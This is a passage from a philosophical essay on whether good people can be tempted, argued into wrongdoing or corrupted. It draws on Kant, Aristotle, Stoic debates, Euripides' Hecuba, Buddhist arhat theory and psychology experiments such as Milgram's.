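Kant's idea of virtue is much closer to what Aristotle called continence. For Kant, virtue is strength, and in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he says that we can recognize strength only by the obstacles it overcomes. A being with no desires contrary to duty would have a holy will, but not virtue. In the *Groundwork*, he imagines a kind man whose grief has left him with no feeling for other people. The man still makes himself help them because it is his duty, and Kant says that his action then has genuine moral worth for the first time.

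Kant thought that the true strength of virtue is a tranquil mind with a firm resolution, so good people need not be in constant turmoil. But he also thought that temptation shows how much a person's principles are worth. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), he quoted a member of the English Parliament as saying that every man has his price, for which he sells himself. Kant left his readers to decide whether this was true. If it is, he wrote, then whether we turn out good or bad depends only on who bids the most and pays most promptly, and no one is righteous.

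Kant's view is severe, because it condemns people who have never taken a bribe but would take one if it were large enough. His reason was that a surveyor who would lie only for a million pounds differs from Bruno only in his price. The offer would only reveal the principle he already lives by.

A lapse need not reveal a bad principle, however. In *Kant's concept of the good*, Tönissen (2018) distinguishes putting one's own interests above morality from frailty, Kant's term for the weakness that can coexist with a good will. The surveyor who takes the million may always have put his own interests first, or he may have panicked and hated himself by the evening. Tönissen also defends a reading of Kant, surprisingly close to Socrates' view, on which all rational willing aims at what is objectively good, so people who do wrong are confused or mistaken about what is good.

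Kant held that people can always refuse to do wrong, even when a temptation or threat is strong enough that they would give in. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), a prince orders a man to give false evidence against someone honourable, and threatens to hang him if he refuses. The man may not dare to say whether he would refuse, but Kant thinks he will admit that he could. Pettit counts some pressures as excuses, whereas Kant denies that any threat can make honesty impossible.

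### Whom do people admire more?

Philosophers on both sides appeal to how we judge people who struggle with temptation. Psychologists have tested these judgments by describing two people who do the same good thing, only one of whom had to overcome a temptation.

In *When the Spirit Is Willing, but the Flesh Is Weak* (2016), Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom reported that adults preferred someone who struggled to do the right thing but did it, while young children preferred someone who did it without a struggle. The Association for Psychological Science's *Adults Value Overcoming Temptation, Kids Value Moral Purity* describes their first experiment, in which 65 children aged three to five and 61 adults judged two girls in a story. Both girls had promised to tidy up and did, but one found it hard because she also wanted to break her promise, while the other found it easy. When asked who should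 get a prize for doing something good, 78 per cent of the children chose the girl who found it easy, and 69 per cent of the adults chose the girl who found it hard. Later studies found a similar pattern with children up to the age of eight, and with stories about helping a sibling and lying to a parent. The result is puzzling because, as Zhao and Kushnir note, other studies show that children consider what a person gives up and how much effort they make.

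McManus, Padilla Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Most people do not “value the struggle”*, found the opposite in adults. In one of their stories, Gabriella and Katy each find a wallet and return it with the cash inside, but Gabriella wants to steal the money and Katy doesn't. The researchers asked a separate group of people to invent situations in which someone who overcame a temptation would seem better than someone who never felt it, and built ten stories from the answers. Even so, between 72 and 75 per cent of participants thought the untempted person was better, depending on how the question was worded. None of the ten stories led most participants to prefer the person who struggled.

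One explanation is that Starmans and Bloom described the untempted child as someone who disliked playing outside, so she gave up nothing by tidying her toys. *Temptation and Virtue* (2025) tested this and found that it mattered, but not enough to reverse the result. Whether the characters were children or adults made no difference. The kind of temptation mattered more. When the temptation was harmless in itself, such as watching football instead of working, people tended to give more credit to the person who resisted. When it would hurt others, they preferred the person who never felt it. But the preference for resisting harmless temptations disappeared when participants read the moral stories first or in a random mix.

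All these differences are small compared with the effect of behaviour. In another study in *Temptation and Virtue*, 133 of 141 people rated conflicted characters who did the right thing as more moral than conflicted characters who did the wrong thing.

This pattern makes sense, though people's admiring something doesn't prove that it is admirable. Philippa Foot, in *Virtues and Vices* (1978), argued that whether difficulty makes an act more virtuous depends on why the act is difficult. If a man finds it hard to return a wallet because he is very poor, he shows more honesty by returning it. If he finds it hard because he likes taking other people's things, the difficulty shows that he isn't very honest. Foot applied this to Kant's example of a kind man whose grief makes it hard for him to help others. She thought he shows great virtue when he helps anyway, but that if he were cold by nature,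 his lack of sympathy would be a defect in the virtue he was exercising.

### Being unable to do wrong

When a seller offers Clara a year's pay to keep quiet about dry rot, she might say, "I can't do that." She knows the words that would deceive her client and could say them, but Bernard Williams argued in *Moral Incapacity* (1993) that people who say "I can't" in such cases can be reporting a real incapacity. Clara's incapacity comes from her reasons, unlike that of a man with vertigo, who cannot climb a ladder even if he has decided to. She considers the offer, or sees at once what it amounts to, and concludes that she can't accept it. That conclusion is both a decision and a discovery about herself. She could still tell a client something false by accident, but she can't knowingly deceive one.

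Harry Frankfurt, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), called something similar *volitional necessity*. His example was Martin Luther, who supposedly declared, "Here I stand; I can do no other." An addict may also be unable to act otherwise, but he may hate the craving that compels him, whereas Luther doesn't want to be able to give in. In a later essay, Frankfurt imagined a mother who decides that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds that she cannot go through with it. Like Huckleberry Finn, she learns from her refusal what she cares about.

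Volitional necessity isn't always good. A gangster may find that he can't betray his boss, and a fanatic may find that he can't spare a heretic. People who say "I can't" are also sometimes wrong. Clara may be unable to lie for a year's pay but discover that she can lie when someone threatens her children.

If Clara really can't cheat, does she deserve credit for not cheating? She is unable to lie because she cares about her clients, unlike the surveyor whose doctors made her incapable of lying, whom we would no more praise for honesty than we would a stone. Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that praise and blame differ here. Being unable to help doing wrong is usually an excuse, but we don't think less of what someone did if she couldn't help doing right because the reasons for it were so clear to her, just as we mean "she couldn't hurt a fly" as a compliment.

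Wolf's answer doesn't explain how Clara became this way. Aristotle thought that people are at least partly responsible for the characters they form by practice. He compared an unjust man to someone who has thrown a stone. The man can't become just merely by wishing to, as the thrower can't call the stone back, but both could have chosen differently at the start. If Aristotle is right, Clara can take some credit for the offers she refused when she could still have accepted them, but less for having had honest parents.

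### Arguments for terrible acts

A person who feels no temptation might still do wrong because someone convinces her that it is right. Good people respond to reasons, and a clever speaker can make bad reasons look good. In Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, Odysseus wants the young Neoptolemus to trick a sick man out of his bow, because the Greeks need it to take Troy. Odysseus asks Neoptolemus to be shameless for one short day and then be known as the most pious of men for the rest of his life. Neoptolemus agrees and gets the bow, but he can't bear what he has done and gives it back.

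Aristotle praised Neoptolemus for abandoning a decision that Odysseus had talked him into. Neoptolemus did so because he took pleasure in telling the truth, which Aristotle considered a noble pleasure. Aristotle also distinguished firmness from stubbornness. The continent man resists his appetites but is sometimes easy to persuade. Opinionated people refuse to give way to argument because they enjoy winning, yet many of them give way easily to their appetites, so refusing to listen is not enough to keep a good person from doing wrong.

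Elizabeth Anscombe recommended refusing to argue in at least one kind of case. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she wrote of someone who thinks, in advance, that it is an open question whether one might have an innocent man executed by the courts: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." She added in a footnote that someone who thinks this in the actual situation is merely a normally tempted human being. Philosophers had put to her the case of a government that must execute an innocent man or face nuclear war. She answered that such examples assume there are only two things one can do, which nobody can know beforehand.

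Anscombe's attitude resembles McDowell's silencing, applied to thought as well as action. A good person doesn't reject executing the innocent by weighing it against its benefits. But Anscombe's refusal doesn't help someone who has already heard the argument and cannot find the mistake in it.

Dismissing an argument just because you know its conclusion is false leads to a paradox about dogmatism, as Saul Kripke showed in a 1972 lecture. Suppose Clara knows that it would be wrong to frame an innocent man. She then knows in advance that any argument that it would be right must be misleading, so she can apparently ignore all such arguments. But anyone who knows anything could reason the same way, and nobody would ever have to consider new evidence against what they know.

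Gilbert Harman answered in *Thought* (1973) that new evidence can destroy knowledge. If Clara hears a strong enough argument, she may no longer know that framing the man is wrong, so she can't use that knowledge to dismiss the argument. This solves the paradox but does not make her any safer, because a sufficiently brilliant sophist could apparently take away her knowledge and leave her ready to frame him.

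How safe a good person is from being argued into doing wrong depends on how strong an argument has to be to persuade them. Zeno argued that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise, and people who could not find his mistake went on believing that fast runners overtake slow ones. Aristotle says that a person's thought is "bound fast" when they dislike a conclusion too much to accept it but cannot refute the argument for it. He didn't think that they should therefore accept the conclusion.

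Someone can find every premise of a valid argument plausible and still reasonably reject its conclusion. The argument shows only that the conclusion is true if all the premises are, so nobody can reasonably be more confident that *all* the premises are true than that the conclusion is. Suppose that five premises together imply that a surgeon should kill a healthy visitor and share out his organs, and that Clara is 99 per cent sure this conclusion is false. Then she should be at least 99 per cent sure that at least one premise is false, even if she can't tell which. If she spreads her doubts evenly, each premise can still seem about 80 per cent likely to be true.

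McDowell gives another reason to doubt the premises. He thinks no set of rules could capture a mature moral outlook, because applying the rules mechanically would eventually produce a result that struck us as wrong. A premise such as "always do whatever saves the most lives" may be an excellent guide in a hospital but fail in the very case where the sophist needs it. Aristotle likewise says that people learn the first principles of action through good habits rather than argument. Someone who could see that murder is wrong without an argument therefore doesn't have to change her mind because she lost a debate about it.

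### Mistaken certainties

The problem with this reply is that people with mistaken moral views can use it too. In 1792 Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Thomas Taylor, a translator of Plato, answered her anonymously that year with *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, a parody that used similar reasoning to give rights to animals. He expected readers to find this so absurd that they would reject the reasoning, and they could do so in good conscience if the absurdity of a conclusion is evidence against its premises. Slaveholders could use the same reply, since they were certain that abolitionists had made a mistake somewhere.

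People do not always act better when they trust argument over revulsion. Himmler's officers had a doctrine that required them to murder Jews. If any of them were horrified by what they saw, their horror was better evidence about what was right than the doctrine was.

Revulsion is therefore some evidence, but how much depends on where it comes from. A slaveholder lived off slavery, so he would probably have been certain it was permissible whether or not it was, and his certainty is very weak evidence. Clara's belief that surgeons shouldn't kill their visitors is better evidence, because she gains nothing from holding it. The same test applies to arguments. Kant warned in the *Groundwork* that people tend to quibble with strict duties to make them fit their wishes, so we should be most suspicious of a clever argument when we want its conclusion to be true.

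It also matters what acting on the argument would involve. Wollstonecraft wanted men to stop denying women an education, and if she had been wrong, little harm would have come from listening to her. Acting on the surgeon's argument means killing someone, which he could not undo if the argument turned out to be wrong. Clara can therefore treat the argument as an unsolved puzzle, discuss it with her friends, and even come to doubt her own view, while refusing to act on it.

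However, refusing to act is not always safe. Huck was certain that helping Jim was theft. If he had waited to find the flaw in that belief before protecting Jim, the men with guns would have taken Jim away first.

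## Can a good person become bad?

A good person can give in to a temptation or a bad argument, regret it, and be no worse afterwards. To become bad, they would have to lose the trait that made them good, and the loss would have to last. The Stoics, whose school began in Athens around 300 BC, disagreed among themselves about whether this can happen.

### Cleanthes and Chrysippus

Cleanthes and Chrysippus, the second and third heads of the Stoic school, disagreed about whether a person who has virtue can lose it. Cleanthes held that nobody can, because virtue rests on a secure grasp of the truth. Chrysippus held that it can be destroyed by drunkenness or melancholy, a serious mental illness that Greek doctors blamed on black bile. Both men were talking about the sage, whom the Stoics thought rarer than the phoenix, as Protopapas-Marneli (2025) notes in *The Stoics on the Good, the Evil and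 the Indifferents*. No complete book by either man survives, and we know of their disagreement mainly from a few lines in Diogenes Laertius, *Vitae philosophorum* (ed. R. D. Hicks, 1925).

Cleanthes' argument has to be pieced together from the Stoic account of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* sets out. The Stoics thought virtue was knowledge of what is good, what is bad and what is neither, and they set a very high standard for knowledge. Someone who could be talked out of believing that theft is wrong never knew it. A person who knows it understands why it is true and can find the fault in any argument against it. The sage also never accepts anything that is less than clear. So she cannot reason her way out of virtue, because that would require a mistake that only someone who already lacked virtue would make.

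This is a good argument that nobody could *persuade* a sage to be bad. But the Stoics described knowledge as "secure and unchangeable by reason", and wine does not affect people by giving them reasons. They also thought that the soul is a body, a mixture of heat and air, and that knowledge is the ruling part of the soul in a certain condition, just as a fist is a hand in a certain condition. Wine could therefore destroy a sage's knowledge by changing the physical condition of his soul. Dubriske (2025), in *Stoicism and the Loss of Virtue*, argues that Chrysippus derived his view from Stoic physics and was right to do so.

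Cleanthes could answer that virtue makes the soul physically stronger. Ahonen (2019), in *Ancient philosophers on mental illness*, thinks Cleanthes did believe this, and connects it with the Stoic belief that a virtuous person's soul could outlive the body. But the strength to outlive the body might not protect the soul from drunkenness during life.

Other ancient thinkers, who were probably also Stoics, debated whether the sage would drink at all. Dillon (2022), in *Will the Wise Man get Drunk?*, describes several of their opinions, recorded by the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria. Some thought the sage could drink safely because his virtue would withstand the wine, as a strong swimmer survives a torrent that would drown a weak one. Others thought he would willingly drink to excess only for something as important as saving his country, as someone might take poison to save another person.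 As an example, Dillon imagines a mad tyrant who will destroy the sage's city unless the sage gets helplessly drunk with him.

The tyrant example makes it hard to read Chrysippus as describing corruption. A sage makes no mistakes, so he would never lose his virtue by drinking carelessly. He could lose it only by falling ill, by swallowing something he couldn't have detected, or by drinking for a good reason. If he drank to save the city, he would do so because he was virtuous, and lose his virtue as a result.

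Chrysippus apparently thought that such a man lost his virtue along with his reason but did not become wicked. Ahonen cites a report by Simplicius, a sixth-century commentator on Aristotle, that the afflicted sage falls into a state that is neither virtue nor vice. This seems to contradict the Stoic doctrine that a man must be just or unjust, as a stick must be straight or crooked, but that doctrine is plausible only for people who can reason. Nobody calls a baby unjust, and the Stoics distinguished the illness that doctors treat from the "madness" they attributed to everyone except the sage.

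Whether he loses his virtue depends on what happens when he recovers. If he wakes up wise the next morning without having to learn anything again, the wine only stopped him from using his virtue, as sleep stops Aristotle's virtuous sleeper. But some illnesses do permanent damage. Some people with frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the front and sides of the brain, begin to steal or stop caring about their families after a lifetime of kindness. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, in *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), questioned the relatives of people with dementia and other brain diseases. Changes in a patient's moral traits did most to make relatives feel that the patient was no longer the same person, which is different from thinking that the same person has turned bad.

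So Chrysippus was right that goodness can be destroyed. Cleanthes may still be right that a perfectly good mind in working order cannot turn itself to evil. Both can also agree with Plutarch, a Platonist who often attacked the Stoics, that bad luck alone cannot make a good person bad. Plutarch wrote that chance can make people ill and take their property, but "cannot make a good, brave, or great-souled person a wicked coward" (the translation is from Sententiae Antiquae's *The Sickness of the Soul*). Plato's Socrates had used the example of a steersman in a storm to defend Simonides' view of misfortune. Plutarch used the same example against that view, arguing that a captain cannot calm the waves but can furl the sail and stay composed.

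### Aristotle's changed friend

Aristotle thought that goodness was very durable but that people could lose it. In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he responds to the Athenian statesman Solon's saying that we should call nobody happy until they are dead. He argues that virtuous activity is the most lasting thing in human life, more permanent even than scientific knowledge. A truly good person bears misfortune nobly and makes the best of any circumstances, as a shoemaker makes the best shoes he can from the leather he has. Disasters like those of Priam, who saw Troy fall and his sons die, can end such a person's happiness but cannot make him wretched, because "he will never do the acts that are hateful and mean".

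In Book IX, however, Aristotle asks what we should do if we accept someone as a friend because he is good, and he then becomes bad. If the friend can still reform, we should help him, even more readily than we would help him save his property. If he can't, we may end the friendship, since he is no longer the kind of man we befriended.

Aristotle says that this friend has *changed*, which suggests that the friend really was good before. In the *Categories*, he also says outright that a good person can become bad. The friend and the happy man of Book I are probably different kinds of people. The happy man has complete virtue, including practical wisdom, while most of us choose our friends from people who are merely decent.

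Book I is also mostly about misfortune, but Aristotle thought people usually lose a virtue the same way they gain it, through what they repeatedly do. A generous woman might take a job among colleagues who laugh at her for lending money. Each year she lends a little less and minds refusing a little less, and by sixty she has become stingy without ever deciding to.

This explains how a decline continues better than how it begins. If she was truly generous, why did she refuse the first loan? Aristotle's fully virtuous person has no wish to be stingy and would not care much about being laughed at. So Aristotle seems to need to say either that her virtue was incomplete or that the situation was so unfamiliar that her old habits gave her no guidance.

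Modern psychology supports his view of gradual moral decline. According to Scientific American's *The Slippery Slope of Ethical Collapse*, people who repeatedly do wrong react to it less and less, so a tenth embezzlement is easier than the first. Honest and brave acts can build on each other in the same way. But *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) points out that most experiments on dishonesty look at only one act or two in a row. They therefore provide little evidence of how twenty years of small refusals affect a generous person.

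### Hecuba

In Euripides' play *Hecuba*, a good person seems to turn bad within a day. Hecuba, the widow of King Priam of Troy, is a slave of the Greeks who destroyed the city. They sacrifice her daughter Polyxena, who dies bravely. Hecuba reflects that good soil can bear a poor crop in bad weather, but that a noble person stays noble whatever happens. Then a servant brings her the body of her youngest son, Polydorus. She and Priam had sent him for safety, with some gold, to their old friend King Polymestor, who murdered him for it. Hecuba lures Polymestor and his two small sons into her tent by promising him more treasure. She and the other women kill the children and blind Polymestor, who prophesies that she will turn into a dog.

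Martha Nussbaum, in *The Fragility of Goodness* (1986), argues that Hecuba loses her good character because good character depends on trust. Promises, friendship and hospitality work only if people take one another's word for things they cannot check, and someone who can no longer do this can hardly be generous or just. Hecuba trusted Polymestor more than anyone, so she concludes from his crime that no promise is safe. Afterwards she treats people as tools. She reminds Agamemnon, the Greek commander, that he sleeps with her daughter Cassandra, and asks for his help in return. She speaks to Polymestor as a friend to get him into the tent.

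Unlike Chrysippus' melancholic sage, Hecuba keeps her wits and plans carefully. If Nussbaum is right, what happens to her is corruption of character rather than damage to the mind. That would also be a problem for Cleanthes, whose sage needs only her own secure knowledge to stay good. If being good includes being open to other people, then part of a person's goodness depends on how other people behave. A more suspicious Hecuba would have been safer but, in Nussbaum's view, less good to begin with.

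It is not obvious that Hecuba becomes bad. Agamemnon hears both sides at the end and decides in her favour. Someone who thinks Polymestor deserved to suffer may see her revenge as rough justice, though his sons had done nothing. One could also say that she commits one terrible act in the worst hours of her life, and that the play ends too soon to show whether she has changed permanently. Polymestor's prophecy is the main sign that she has.

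A play cannot show how often this happens, and many people who suffer betrayal become careful without becoming cruel. Nussbaum needs to show only that it *can* happen, and she finds support in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, which describes old people as distrustful and small-minded because others have often deceived them. Aristotle therefore seems to accept that ordinary disappointments can wear away the generosity that Hecuba loses all at once.

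### Can an arhat fall back?

Buddhist schools in ancient India had a similar debate about the *arhat*, a person who has reached liberation. An arhat has got rid of greed, hatred and delusion and will not be reborn. The Theravāda school denied that an arhat could fall back, and argued against the idea in the *Kathāvatthu*, a collection of disputed questions. The Sarvāstivāda school held that some arhats could. It distinguished six kinds of arhat and held that only the "unshakeable" kind could not fall back. The others depended to some extent on favourable conditions, such as good health and a suitable place to live.

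Both sides had to explain the story of Godhika, a monk who reached a temporary liberation of mind six times and lost it each time. When he reached it a seventh time, he killed himself before he could lose it again, and the Buddha declared that he had attained final nirvana. The Sarvāstivādins thought he was an arhat who kept falling back. Their opponents replied that he had lost only a state of meditation and had become an arhat at the moment of his death.

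In his *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya*, the fourth- or fifth-century philosopher Vasubandhu recorded the arguments about whether an arhat can fall back. The Sarvāstivādins' opponents held that desires grow from something like seeds, and that an arhat has burnt the seeds, so desire cannot grow back. The Sarvāstivādins answered that an attractive object can sometimes be enough to arouse desire again. But even they agreed that nobody falls back from the *first* stage of the path, which people reach by seeing through errors such as the belief in a permanent self. Beautiful things exist and remain pleasant, whereas no permanent self exists to draw people back into believing in it.

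This distinction is useful outside Buddhism. Someone who has learned how a conjuror does a trick will not be fooled by it again, but a person who gave up smoking ten years ago may start again tomorrow. Cleanthes' argument is strongest if virtue consists entirely of knowledge like the first person's. If being good also means having quiet desires, then part of it may be open to relapse, as giving up smoking is.

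The Sarvāstivādins thought that an arhat could fall from liberation without becoming wicked. They held that he would do nothing an arhat should not do, and that he would recover his liberation before he died. Their dispute was about whether liberation, once reached, is final.

### Free but unable to sin

Christians have traditionally believed that the blessed in heaven are free and can never sin. Augustine wrote in the early fifth century that Adam had been *able not to sin*, while the blessed will be *unable to sin* and will be freer for it. But if freedom means being able to choose between good and evil, the blessed would be safe from sin only because they had lost their freedom.

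Anselm, an eleventh-century monk who became Archbishop of Canterbury, rejected that account of freedom. In *On Freedom of Choice*, he argues that God and the good angels cannot sin, yet nobody is freer. He defines freedom as the power to keep one's will upright for the sake of uprightness. The ability to sin is not part of that power, just as the ability to drop things is not part of a strong grip. Someone who has an upright will and cannot lose it is therefore freer than someone who could lose it.

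Anselm still had to explain why the good angels deserve any credit. In *On the Fall of the Devil* he says that all the angels could once have sinned. Some reached for a good that God had not granted them, and fell. The others wanted it too but preferred to keep their justice. God then gave them that good, so they have nothing left to want that could lead them to sin. If that were the only reason they stayed good, they would be no better than Bruno, the surveyor who has never been offered a large enough bribe. But they deserve credit because they chose justice when they could still have sinned to get something they wanted.

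Timothy Pawl and Kevin Timpe gave a similar account of human beings in *Incompatibilism, Sin, and Free Will in Heaven* (2009). They think people are not free if causes beyond their control determine everything they do. But they argue that people on earth can freely form characters that eventually make sin impossible for them, just as Clara's honesty makes it impossible for her to cheat a client. In their view, people in heaven remain free because they formed their own characters and can still choose among many good things.

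One difficulty is that hardly anyone dies with a perfect character. A thief who repents on his deathbed has had no time to form one. If God perfects his character for him, his inability to sin is mostly God's doing, and one may ask why God did not make everyone unable to sin from the start. Pawl and Timpe can answer that a character is worth more if its owner helped to form it, though the thief did very little to form his.

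Their account shows that a person could be both free and permanently good, but not that anyone alive is. On both their view and Anselm's, creatures who cannot fall were once able to.

### "He was never truly good"

When someone admired for their goodness repeatedly does something dreadful, people often say that the person was never truly good. The First Letter of John makes a similar claim about people who had left the Christian community, saying that they would have stayed if they had really belonged. If this is right about goodness, no good person ever becomes bad, and people who appear to have done so only seemed good before.

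Suppose that Clara, after thirty years of honest reports, accepts a seller's money to keep quiet about dry rot, and is soon doing it every month. Her neighbour says that she was never truly honest. If we show him her diaries and the letters in which she turned down earlier bribes, and he answers that none of it matters because an honest woman would not have ended up like this, then he is using "truly honest" to mean, among other things, "never becomes dishonest", and nothing Clara did in those thirty years could count against his claim. The philosopher Antony Flew named this move "no true Scotsman" in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975), after a man who insists that no Scotsman would commit a certain crime, hears of one who has, and replies that no *true* Scotsman would.

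The neighbour may instead mean that Clara would always have taken a bribe this large but nobody had offered her one. That is a claim about what she was like before she took it, and evidence can count for or against it. If the largest bribe she ever refused was a tenth of the one she took, he may well be right. If she turned down the same sum ten years ago, when she needed money just as badly and was no more likely to get caught, he is probably wrong, and she has changed.

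Polymestor may well have had a hidden weakness all along. He looked after Polydorus well while Troy stood and killed him once it had fallen and nobody was left to protect the boy, so his character need not have changed. Hecuba's case is less clear. In the play, she reminds Odysseus that she let him go when he came into Troy as a spy and was at her mercy, so she had once spared an enemy. But Odysseus had not killed her child, and a sceptic can say that she would always have taken revenge on a man who had.

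The neighbour could still reply that, even if Clara would once have refused the money, she was always the sort of person whom ten years of debt and crooked colleagues would make dishonest. This may well be true, but it does not show that she was dishonest before those years. Like Nagel's emigrant, she could be corruptible without yet being corrupt, just as a new iron railing that will rust if nobody paints it can still bear a man's weight today.

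Defining goodness so that nobody can lose it also has a serious drawback. Imagine two women who are exactly alike at forty in their motives, habits and everything they would do. One dies in a car crash that year, and the other turns bad at sixty. If truly good people never turn bad, the second woman was not good even at forty, while the first may have been, although there was no difference between them at that age.

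On this definition, nobody could know that a living person is good, since that person might still turn bad. A defender could reply that few people with Clara's record go wrong, so we can be fairly confident that she is good. But that reply works only if being good means never turning bad. If it means being unable to turn bad, even a whole life without wrongdoing would not be enough to show that someone was good. Parents could not point to anyone as an example of a good person, and nobody could choose a friend for being good, as Aristotle thought the best friends do.

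The definition is also bad for the people who rely on it. A man who is sure that he is good, and that good people never become bad, has no reason to worry about the company he keeps or the small lies he has begun to tell.

### How many bad acts does it take?

In practice, people decide that someone has changed on much less evidence than a lifetime. Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien studied this in *The Tipping Point of Moral Change* (2016), and Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes one of their experiments. Participants read about Barbara, an office worker who sometimes held the door for colleagues or paid them compliments, and sometimes jumped queues or spread gossip. They imagined that her behaviour changed for the better or for the worse, and judged how many weeks the change would have to last before she had become a morally different person. They needed only a few bad acts to decide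 that she had got worse, but many good ones to decide that she had improved, and they gave her no extra credit for merely giving up her unpleasant habits.

This could be a reasonable way to judge. Bad people often behave well because it benefits them, as Bruno does, whereas good people seldom gain much by behaving badly. We may therefore learn more about a person from a bad act than from a good one. But that hardly explains why a few weeks of gossip should reveal a new character. O'Brien and Klein also found the same pattern outside morality, in a companion paper, *The Tipping Point of Perceived Change* (2016). People needed fewer bad grades to conclude that a student had declined than good grades to conclude that one had improved. A student gains nothing by faking poor grades, so a general readiness to see decline probably explains at least part of how people judged Barbara.

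People do not entirely disregard a good record, however. In one experiment in *Moral contamination*, participants read about a good person who deliberately broke a child's arm. They blamed this person as much as they would have blamed anyone else, but thought the person less likely than a stranger to do it again.

Klein and O'Brien's participants judged imaginary people, so their answers don't measure how often real people go bad. The answers also don't show that most people reject the idea that someone who goes bad was never truly good. The researchers asked when Barbara had changed, so participants who thought she had always been a gossip at heart had no good way to say so.

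## How easily are people swayed in practice?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people behave when they can help or harm a stranger, and have often found that a small change in the situation greatly affects what people do. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris concluded that most people do not have virtues such as compassion, at least as Aristotle's followers describe them. Their view is a form of *situationism*, which holds that behaviour depends more on small features of the situation than on broad traits of character.

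### From the experiments to the conclusion

Harman and Doris argued against *global* traits. Someone with the global trait of honesty is consistently honest, both within one kind of situation and across very different kinds, including ones that make honesty hard. A man who never cheats at cards but lies on his tax return every year has at most a *local* trait, honesty at cards, and Harman and Doris did not object to local traits.

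The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) sets out the first stage of their argument roughly like this:

1. If most people had global virtues or vices, psychologists who ran suitable experiments would find most people behaving accordingly.
2. Psychologists have run such experiments and have not found this.
3. So most people do not have global virtues or vices.

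In the second stage, Harman and Doris argued that this is a serious problem for Aristotelian ethics, according to which people act as they do because of their characters and should acquire better ones. In *Lack of Character*, Doris (2002) summed up his view, crudely, as he admitted, as "people typically lack character", but he allowed that a few people might be virtuous.

Harman and Doris were troubled that people seemed to respond to things that don't matter morally and to ignore things that do. A compassionate person helps because someone needs help, and the need is the same whether or not the helper has just found a coin. The argument does not depend on people behaving badly, and in some versions of the experiments nearly everyone behaves well.

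### Four experiments

In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin-return slots of some public telephones but not others. As each caller walked away, a woman nearby dropped a folder of papers. Fourteen of the 16 callers who had found a dime helped her pick up the papers, compared with one of the 25 who had not.

Bibb Latané and Judith Rodin (1969) had students fill in a questionnaire while a woman worked in the next room. The students heard a crash, a scream and then moans, as if something heavy had fallen on her. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who was working for the researchers and took no notice. Many of the students who did nothing said afterwards that they hadn't been sure what had happened, or hadn't thought it was serious.

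John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. Some were going to speak about careers, and the rest about the Good Samaritan, who stops for a wounded stranger after two religious men have passed him by. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Among students who thought they had time to spare, 63 per cent offered help, compared with 45 per cent of those who thought they were just on time and 10 per cent of those who thought they were late. Of the students about to discuss the Good Samaritan, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. That difference could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

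The most disturbing evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. In the fifth version, each of 40 men played a "teacher" who was told to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks rose in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks, but he had mentioned heart trouble, and from 150 volts he demanded to be let out. By 270 volts he was screaming, and later he fell silent. Whenever the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on. Thirty-two of the 40 men went to at least 270 volts, and 26 went to 450.

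*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) reported that 26 of 40 men gave the maximum shock in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the learner did not cry out. So the learner's screams and bad heart in the later version made no difference to how many men went all the way. This supports Harman and Doris better than the obedience itself does, because a compassionate person would surely have responded to the screams.

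### Which results have held up?

The dime experiment is the weakest. Two other teams repeated it in the 1970s and did not find the effect. Many studies have found that a good mood makes people more helpful, so Isen and Levin may have been right about the general tendency, but the large difference they found among 41 callers is unreliable. Doris also cited Philip Zimbardo's mock prison, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. Critics have since raised doubts serious enough that some want the study removed from psychology textbooks.

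Mark Alfano argues in *A plague on both your houses* that the studies most troubling for virtue, in which something trivial and morally irrelevant outweighs personality, replicate poorly or not at all. He contrasts these trivial influences with temptation, which believers in virtue have always known how to explain. His criticism fits the dime study. It is less clear whether it fits the seminarian study, since being late is a trivial reason to ignore a sick man but an ordinary reason to hurry. In that study, Darley and Batson had only ten students in the most hurried group and eight in the least hurried, so their exact percentages are unreliable.

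Later research supports a weaker form of Latané and Rodin's result. Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011) combined more than a hundred results and found that people are generally less likely to help when others are present, but that the difference shrinks when the emergency is clearly dangerous. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom, and found that at least one bystander stepped in during 90.9 per cent of them.

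That figure doesn't contradict Latané and Rodin, because Philpot and colleagues counted conflicts in which *anyone* intervened. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four of them intervened. If each of 16 people had a 14 per cent chance of stepping in, and they decided independently, somebody would step in about 91 per cent of the time. A victim in a crowded street can therefore expect help even though most of the crowd will do nothing. Some of those who did nothing may have had a good excuse, since there is less need to intervene when three people are already pulling the fighters apart.

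### What did Milgram find?

Milgram's main finding has been much easier to repeat. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) stopped sessions at 150 volts to protect participants and found that 70 per cent were ready to go on. Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues reported in 2025 that obedience was still close to its 1960s level.

The Milgram experiment was a series of more than twenty experiments, and their results varied widely. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 of the versions and found that 43.6 per cent of the 740 participants went to 450 volts. The table gives some of the figures behind that average.

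| Version of the experiment | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else presses the switch while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| The learner mentions heart trouble (the fifth version) | 26 of 40 |
| The same, with different actors | 20 of 40 |
| The participant holds the learner's hand on the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
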